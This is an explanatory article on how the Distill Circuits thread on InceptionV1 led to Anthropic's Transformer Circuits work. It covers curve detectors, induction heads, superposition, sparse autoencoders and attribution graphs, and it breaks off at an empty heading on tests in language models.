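# How the Distill Circuits thread shaped transformer circuits research and mechanistic interpretability

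## The Distill Circuits thread and its authors' move to Anthropic

The Circuits thread was a series of nine short articles in Distill, an online machine learning journal, that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Its authors, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, tried to explain how a single image-recognition network works by examining its parts one at a time. In December 2021, a group at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, began a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, which applied the approach to language models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes the Distill thread as the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

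### Neural networks and transformers

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation, a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of earlier ones. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's answers are good enough, so the people who build a network usually cannot say how it reaches its answers.

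The activations of a layer with n neurons are a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. *The Story So Far*, an explainer for lay readers, gives an example of three neurons whose average activations on the subject of cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate for a "cat direction". A single neuron corresponds to an arrow along one axis.

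*Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares a trained network to a compiled program for which nobody wrote source code. In this comparison, neurons or directions correspond to the program's variables, activations to its state at a given moment, and weights to the compiled instructions. Mechanistic interpretability aims to recover something like the source code.

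Language models have a different design, the transformer. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through two kinds of layer, which alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text, so that the calculation at the word "it" can use a noun eight words back. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer contains the neurons and processes each token's position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers read. At the end, the model converts this sum into a score for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, has 96 layers. InceptionV1, the network studied in the Distill thread, has no attention layers.

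### The thread and its three claims

InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It has about 10,000 neurons, which Distill considered a large number but still manageable for a group, and the plan was to study them one by one. A paper on a handful of neurons would have been an odd submission elsewhere, so the journal created a format that combined short articles, to be read as early exploratory work, with critical commentary from invited experts in neighbouring fields. Discussion took place in an open Slack channel, where anyone could propose an article. The thread's existing authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

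The channel had more than 300 members in 2020. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) counted about 20 of them as active. Olah estimated that the team understood some 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the earliest layers, but admitted in the same slides that no human yet understood any non-trivial network.

Three claims about neural networks in general held the project together. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called them speculative and cited as a precedent the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. His third, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought strong claims were worth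 making even at the risk of being wrong.

"Zoom In" first claims that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. Its glossary defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to an input, and a meaningful feature as one that responds to something people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The paper mostly examines single neurons, but allows that other directions might sometimes work better.

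The claim about circuits was that weights connect features into structures that people can also understand. A circuit is a part of the network made up of some features and the weights between them. If two features are directions n₁ and n₂ in adjacent layers, and W is the matrix of weights between those layers, the strength of their connection is n₁Wn₂ᵀ. In a simple case, a car-detecting neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 has positive weights from window neurons at the top of the image patch it covers and from wheel neurons at the bottom.

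Universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks, had the least evidence. The authors called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other family of simple features in four networks with different designs, and a couple of low-level features had also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They did not think the whole research program depended on universality. If it proved false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few especially important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

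### Curve detectors

The most thorough work in the thread concerns ten neurons in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, in its own range of orientations. The team chose curves tactically, because they are easy to draw and fall between edges and more complex features such as ears or faces. Almost everyone accepted that image networks contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubted reports of neurons for the more complex features and suspected that such networks respond mainly to texture.

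Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, carried out many of the experiments. Four of the arguments concern how the neurons respond to images:

1. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly alters the pixels so as to raise one neuron's activation. For these neurons it produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. Since everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, the link is causal.
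2. The ImageNet pictures with the highest activations contain curves in the expected orientation. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. The labels separated cleanly by how strongly the neuron 3b:379 had fired.
3. Drawings of curves excited the neurons enormously, up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Straight lines and sharp corners had much weaker effects.
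4. When the researchers rotated a picture that excited one detector, its activation faded and that of the detector for the next orientation rose.

The other three arguments come from the weights:

5. Simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer feed the ten neurons through 5×5 grids of weights, one weight for each relative position. Where the orientations are similar, the positive weights trace an arc, so that a piece of curve at any point along it raises the activation. Early detectors for the opposite orientation lower it.
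6. The later neurons that draw on curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles, spirals and rounded three-dimensional surfaces.
7. Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, using only the team's account of how curve detection works. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the result with the original and found similar responses to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations.

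The hand-written circuit is the strongest of these pieces of evidence, because a vague or mistaken account would not have produced working weights. However, the comparison used drawings, so it shows that the algorithm is sufficient for detecting clean curves but is weaker evidence of what the original neurons do on photographs. The copy also lacked the original's tolerance for changes in colour and texture.

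Weak activations were the main unresolved problem. Neuron 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases, usually faintly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the pictures that activated it. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and a further analysis found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated pictures. Their explanation may well be right, but the further analysis relied on visualisations made from the network's own activations and weights, so the hand labels no longer provide an independent check. They also found that barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift an activation by several standard deviations, and they had no settled explanation for why the neurons responded mildly to short lines perpendicular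 to the curve.

The ten detectors were supposed to cover all 360 degrees between them, but the plots in the original paper had two large gaps and some smaller ones. The paper gave "double curve" neurons, which respond to two quite different orientations, as part of the explanation. Four years later, Gorton studied the same network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Some of the resulting features were curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. One double-curve neuron decomposed mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton penalised dense solutions more heavily. These were early examples and Gorton did not claim a systematic result, but they are a problem for neuron-by-neuron study, which had missed members of the best-understood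 family in the network.

The work was also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week for the curve family but spent months on it. They argued that anyone can grasp the basics of a family at a glance, from a feature visualisation and some sample pictures, and that they had spent the months studying this one in depth.

### Polysemantic neurons

A weight can be understood only if the neurons it connects can be understood. InceptionV1 has a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately, which shows that the neuron is not detecting some subtle property common to all three. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a major obstacle.

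If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them has to represent 25 possible connections, one for each pair of meanings. A large positive weight might reflect a sensible link between two of the meanings or a side effect of some other pair, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell which. A chain of three such neurons has 125 possible combinations.

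The authors suspected that networks fit in more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which they called superposition. They hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features, or to train one without polysemantic neurons. In 2020, nobody knew how common such neurons were.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, had worked at Google Brain, co-founded Distill and led interpretability research at OpenAI, according to Olah's website. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. Nick Cammarata later took up the work, extended it to larger circuits and studied curves in detail.

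On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". It did not name them, but Olah was one. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that he and Olah decided to apply interpretability to language when they "left to start Anthropic". The thread was still running, and *Curve Circuits* came out a month after the announcement.

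Of the Distill thread's nine authors, only Olah is among the 25 authors of the first Transformer Circuits paper, by Elhage and colleagues. That paper's authors also include Amodei, Amanda Askell, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, all of whom *Zoom In* had thanked for comments or support. Shan Carter, another of the nine, had joined Anthropic by April 2024, when Carter and Olah both signed an item on open research jobs in its *Circuits Updates* (2024). Cammarata appears to have stayed at OpenAI, though the evidence is indirect. In *William S's Shortform*, William S describes working there between 2021 and 2024 and turning an idea of Cammarata's into a method that uses one language model to write explanations of features in another.

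Anthropic's team acknowledges on the home page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that its work on transformers "builds heavily" on the "Original Distill Circuits Thread", which the page lists among its own entries. According to the page, the team created a separate website because it wanted to publish interactive articles and Distill, where it would once have submitted them, had gone on hiatus. The team also kept some of Distill's informality, asking readers to treat its 2024 updates like a colleague's preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting. But Distill had invited anyone in the Slack channel to contribute, whereas the first transformer paper listed Anthropic as the only affiliation.

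Three disputes followed the move. The first is whether circuit analysis carries over to language models, whose attention layers contain mechanisms with no counterpart in InceptionV1, such as the induction heads that continue repeated text. The second is whether to study neurons or learned features. In that dispute, Cammarata has since rejected one of the thread's best-known findings. The third is whether people who want to make AI systems safe should aim to reverse-engineer whole networks.

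## Does circuit analysis carry over to language models?

The Distill team worked out what each neuron responds to and then read the weights between neurons. Transformers make both steps harder. An attention layer consists of attention heads working in parallel rather than neurons, and the residual stream contains no neurons either. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues therefore began with transformers that had at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

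### Rewriting the transformer

Each layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Because the stream is only a sum, a researcher can multiply one layer's output matrix by any later layer's input matrix to get the "virtual weights" between the two, even if many layers lie between them. These weights are something like the direct connections that the Distill team read in InceptionV1. But there is no particular reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to be meaningful, because one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

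The heads in an attention layer work independently and the layer adds their outputs, so researchers can study them one at a time. Textbooks usually describe the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying the combined vector by one large matrix. Multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products gives exactly the same output.

A head also does two separable things. Its QK (query-key) circuit determines where it attends. The head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position so far, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. Its OV (output-value) circuit determines what it copies from the positions it attends to, and so which next tokens become more likely.

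For a model with one attention layer, the whole calculation becomes a sum:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

- T is the whole model, from tokens to next-token scores.
- W_E is the embedding matrix, which turns a token into a vector, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns a vector into scores.
- The sign ⊗ pairs an operation across positions, on its left, with an operation on the vector at each position, on its right.
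- Id is the identity, which moves nothing between positions.
- Σ_h adds up the terms for all the heads h.
- A^h is the attention pattern of head h, a table of how much each position attends to itself and to each earlier one.
- W_OV^h is the product of the two matrices with which the head reads from one position and writes to another.

The term Id ⊗ W_U W_E can use only the current token, so it learns common pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". All information from earlier in the text comes through the attention heads. Each head's attention pattern is A^h = softmax(tᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E t), where t stands for the tokens, W_QK^h combines the head's query and key matrices, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The equations leave out biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling step), which the authors considered superficial.

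### One layer: skip-trigrams

When multiplied out this way, the QK and OV matrices have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so each entry corresponds to a pair of tokens. Together they describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, change the probability of C". For example, one head makes "nes" more likely when "Israel" came earlier and the current token is "K", as in "Knesset".

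The split between the two circuits also explains a mistake. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit links "keep" with "in" and "at", and its OV circuit links "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Neither circuit represents all three words together, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers could derive this small bug from the weights, which is the kind of explanation reverse-engineering is supposed to provide.

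Most heads copied. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads had OV matrices with mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that attending to a token raises the score of that token or similar ones. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" acknowledges that this statistic isn't proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens, but it agreed with what inspecting the weights showed.

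"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding a one-layer, attention-only transformer to knowing how to query a large database. No algorithmic mystery remains, but the model contains too much for anyone to hold in their head. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single expanded OV matrix has some 2.5 billion entries.

### Two layers: induction heads

With a second layer, a later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, its keys or the values it copies, which the paper calls Q-, K- and V-composition. In the two-layer model that the team analyzed, the only significant composition seemed to be K-composition between a single first-layer head, which attends mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. These second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before.

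One of the team's test passages was the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in which the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the name has appeared once and the text has now reached another "D":

1. At the earlier "urs", the previous-token head attends to the "D" just before it and adds that information to the residual stream at "urs".
2. The induction head builds its key for "urs" from this information, so the key represents "D".
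3. At the new "D", the induction head's query also represents "D". It matches the key at "urs", and the head attends there.
4. The OV circuit copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

After "urs" is added to the text, the model predicts "ley" by the same steps. Without the previous-token head, the query would match the earlier "D" itself, and the induction head could only predict another "D". If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

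The team then tested the induction heads on a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others does not help with such a sequence, yet the heads still attended to the right tokens. The weights also fitted the explanation, since the matrices for matching and copying both had strongly positive eigenvalues. Behaviour and weights therefore both supported the explanation, as they had for the curve detectors.

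However, the figure showing the composition between heads was wrong. Olah later published a correction that traced the error to a bug in the team's software. The central mechanism still held, including the link to the previous-token head, but the model was more complicated than the paper had suggested. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

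A language model usually predicts better the more text it has already read. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) called this in-context learning and measured it as the drop in loss, or prediction error, from the 50th token to the 500th. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. To test this, they studied 34 models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 experiments in which they removed an attention head.

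In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The models predicted the 500th token better than the 50th, and this gap in loss grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same phase change, and the loss curve showed a bump. The models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

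The team also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. They changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, which removes the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

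The case for large models was more indirect. Some heads that copied random sequences also did more abstract work: one attended to the matching word across English, French and German versions of a sentence. The mechanism could plausibly extend to such cases if it matched meanings instead of exact tokens, and the training curves of large models looked much like those of small ones. But the team had no removal experiments on its full-scale models, and only about 15 snapshots of their training. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence accordingly:

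| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also suggests that the phase change might instead be the point at which a model first learns to combine layers, in which case induction heads would be only one of several mechanisms to appear then.

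Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model must complete the next one. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Some of these function vector heads behaved like induction heads, but others did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

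Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy. But in models with more than a billion parameters, when the researchers spared the induction heads that were also among the top 2% of function vector heads, removing the rest did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy severely even when the researchers spared the strongest induction heads. On Olsson's loss measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger.

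So the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning and chosen the one based on loss, but their broader suggestion that induction heads might also explain abstract tasks received little support.

Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might be a necessary stepping stone to few-shot learning, because many function vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training and the reverse never happened. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a version of this idea by training a one-billion-parameter model with a loss that excluded the 31.7% of tokens that induction could predict. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of an ordinarily trained model, and the phase change disappeared. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that call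 for more than copying, it averaged 19.5% against the ordinary model's 20.6%. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the right answer, it scored higher than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

Function vector heads still formed in this model, so they do not seem to need the sudden arrival of induction heads. Induction heads could still make a smaller contribution, because one strong prefix-matching head remained, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The main results also come from one training run per condition, and accuracy was low on several tasks.

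In contrast, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that suppressing the formation of induction heads during training weakens in-context learning and that encouraging their formation strengthens it. But it used a version of Olsson's loss measure, and Şahin and colleagues found that such measures mostly reflect copying. When they looked only at tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement. Induction heads therefore explain a good deal of how models use repetition, which is common in real text, but probably not how large models learn a new task from examples.

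### Universality in language models

Induction heads are also the best test so far of universality, which *Zoom In* supported with anecdotal evidence from a few image networks. Olsson and colleagues found them in all their models with more than one layer. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports them in all eight small open models it covers. Their scores on the standard test range from 0.869 to 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011.

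However, Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, because the weights of large models were too hard to analyse. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, they saw signs of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. This gives the same result as in the "Dursley" example through a different computation.

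The importance of the heads also varies between models and architectures. *Reading Without a Reader* found that removing the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in three models but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot learning in their smallest model but not in larger ones, and took this as evidence against strong versions of universality. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly depend more on induction heads than standard models do.

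Universality has held up well for induction heads, at least in their behaviour. A researcher can expect to find them in a new language model, but won't know in advance how they work there or how much they matter.

### The missing MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the Circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought" for language models, but they had rethought only part of it. Their method could not explain MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. It could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers.

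The Framework paper proposed a way to study the neurons in a one-layer model. One can multiply out the weights from each token to each neuron, either directly or through a given attention head, and read them much as the Distill team read InceptionV1. The weights differ by attention head, rather than by relative position as in an image network. This only helps if the neurons have clear meanings, and its researchers had little success interpreting them, except for some about 5% of the way through a model that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In deeper models, the neurons' non-linear response also prevents researchers from multiplying straight through an MLP layer, as they can with attention. The paper thus solved the problem that was new in transformers, but the older problem of polysemantic neurons remained, and was worse than in InceptionV1.

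### Circuits for other tasks

Induction heads remain the field's standard example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives them three case studies. Other groups soon looked for circuits behind less mechanical behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Their circuit for this task, called indirect object identification, has 26 attention heads in seven classes. They tested whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, leaves anything out or includes anything unnecessary. The tests supported the explanation but also showed gaps in it.

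Such work took a lot of manual effort. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated one step of it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the model's output, replacing the activation at each connection with one from an altered prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The algorithm failed at some settings, though, and people still have to work out what the remaining parts do.

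Later work has raised doubts about what these methods find. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran popular methods with resampled data, reworded prompts and different settings, and found that small changes often produced very different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method that gives more consistent results when the data are resampled, but finds that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits in the model itself. If so, it may be very hard to find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in many ways.

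In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several variants of each of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant and checked whether it also worked on the others. Only 43 of 136 pairs of circuits transferred in both directions. The figure was 3 of 21 for indirect object identification but 9 of 9 for continuing a repeated sequence, the task that induction heads perform. The induction circuit, the best known in language models, is therefore an unusually favourable case.

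Their other experiment undermines the common practice of judging a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. They ran circuit discovery on a mixture of sums and questions about which object is in which box, two tasks for which the model uses different mechanisms. The resulting circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well on both, so a circuit can pass this test and still combine several mechanisms that its discoverers take for one.

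The components identified in a circuit can vary even when the underlying algorithm stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when researchers disable an important head, backup heads often take over its function, so several different circuits can adequately describe the same model. The paper also cites a study that followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual components changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and tended to recur in models of different sizes. This is a looser kind of universality than similar weights in different networks, and it may be more realistic for language models.

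## Should researchers study neurons or learned features?

Elhage and colleagues could not extend circuit analysis to MLP layers because few neurons seemed to have clear meanings. The usual explanation has been superposition, which the Distill thread introduced with a single example. In InceptionV1, a neuron that detects cars feeds several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, and that layer has no neuron devoted to cars. Olah and colleagues inferred that the network was spreading its car feature over the dog neurons to save space. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. The researchers thought the mixing was "in some sense, deliberate", since the network already had a pure car neuron before combining it with other features.

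If neurons mix several features, researchers have to separate the features before they can make sense of the neurons, usually by training a second network. Otherwise, they can study neurons directly, as the Distill team did with curve detectors. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, announced that they had misread it.

### How two features can share a dimension

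A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether small networks would exploit this. They made up the features themselves, so they knew what the right answer was. Each network had to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then recover the original:

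x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is its transpose, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was absent (zero) with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x', counting errors in more important features more heavily.

In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, the network stores only the difference h = x₁ − x₂:

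| Input (x₁, x₂) | Stored number h | Output (x₁', x₂') |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network recovers either feature when it appears alone but loses both when they appear together. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often they appear together. If each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other, and both are equally important, the average squared error is p²/3. Storing the first feature and ignoring the second gives an error of p/3. For features that are present 1% of the time, sharing therefore cuts the error by a factor of 100. If both features are always present, the network does better by storing one of them and using b to output the average value of the other.

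The ReLU is essential. Without it, the input (1, 0) would produce (1, −1), and a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

Trained networks behaved much like this. With 20 features and five dimensions, they stored only the five most important features when all were common. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more complicated arrangements. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a real network might be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, but they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their experiments showed that superposition can happen but did not show that it explains the dog neurons.

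### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this compression. It takes a layer's activations a, computes a much longer list of feature activations f = ReLU(Ea + c), and uses them to reconstruct the original as â = Df + d. The matrices E and D and the constants c and d come from training, which minimises

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_k)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Researchers typically fix the columns' length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making f smaller and D larger. They also choose the number of features k and the strength of the penalty λ, so the number of features they find is partly their decision.

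*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer. Olah and Carter from the Distill thread were co-authors. The model's MLP layer had 512 neurons, and the autoencoder in the main analysis had 4,096 features, including some for Hebrew text, DNA sequences and legal language. On a 14-point scale of interpretability, the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

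*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended this to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with autoencoders of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set this feature's activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that features could affect behaviour, but identifying features does not show how they connect to form circuits.

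Anthropic's researchers returned to circuits in 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that predicts the outputs of MLP layers instead of reproducing its own input. They then built a map, called an attribution graph, for one prompt at a time:

1. They ran the model on the prompt and replaced its MLP neurons with the transcoder's features. An error term made up for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
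2. They fixed the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The input to each feature was then a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
3. They calculated each contribution and deleted the weak ones.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". Replacing them with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The Distill team had done something similar with neurons for windows, wheels and cars, but here the nodes are learned features and the graph applies to one prompt.

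The method has serious limitations, most of which the team listed itself. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends where it does. The QK circuit determines this, and it is half of the explanation of induction heads. The error terms can hide important steps, and the transcoder may compute the right output in a different way from the model. The team got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

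Autoencoders also lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to convert worse predictions into an equivalent loss of computing power correctly, but agreed that nobody knew how to evaluate autoencoders. DeepMind later found autoencoders disappointing on practical tasks.

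A more basic problem is that readable features need not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random. The features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained models. Text itself has a lot of structure, which activations can preserve and an autoencoder can pick up even if the model has learned nothing. High interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the features, although interventions like the one with Texas and California are better evidence.

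### The case for neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the second network is mostly unnecessary. Its main objection to the car circuit is that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to store the car feature. Superposition requires a way to recover the feature, which the toy networks had in Wᵀ. Cammarata now considers the connections ordinary generalisation. Cammarata also never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

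The essay gives a different explanation for InceptionV1's last layer, where the Distill team had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but added later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. This made 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest networks had less specific neurons, with one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, but their neurons were not the most muddled, as they should have been if lack of space caused superposition.

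This is the essay's best evidence because it comes from changing a suspected cause and observing the effect. But it is evidence about image classifiers, and it depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

Cammarata thinks much of the remaining polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

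For language models, the essay's main estimate is about neuron "poles", the positive and negative signs a neuron's output can take. InceptionV1's neurons are never negative, but a neuron in a model such as Qwen3-32B multiplies two sums of its inputs and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. This does not mean that 90% of neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron's two poles may have different jobs.

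Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. The percentages still contrast sharply with a 2023 result from an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, which judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the two studies used different models, tools and standards, so it's hard to know how much of the difference comes from the neurons.

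### Tests in language models

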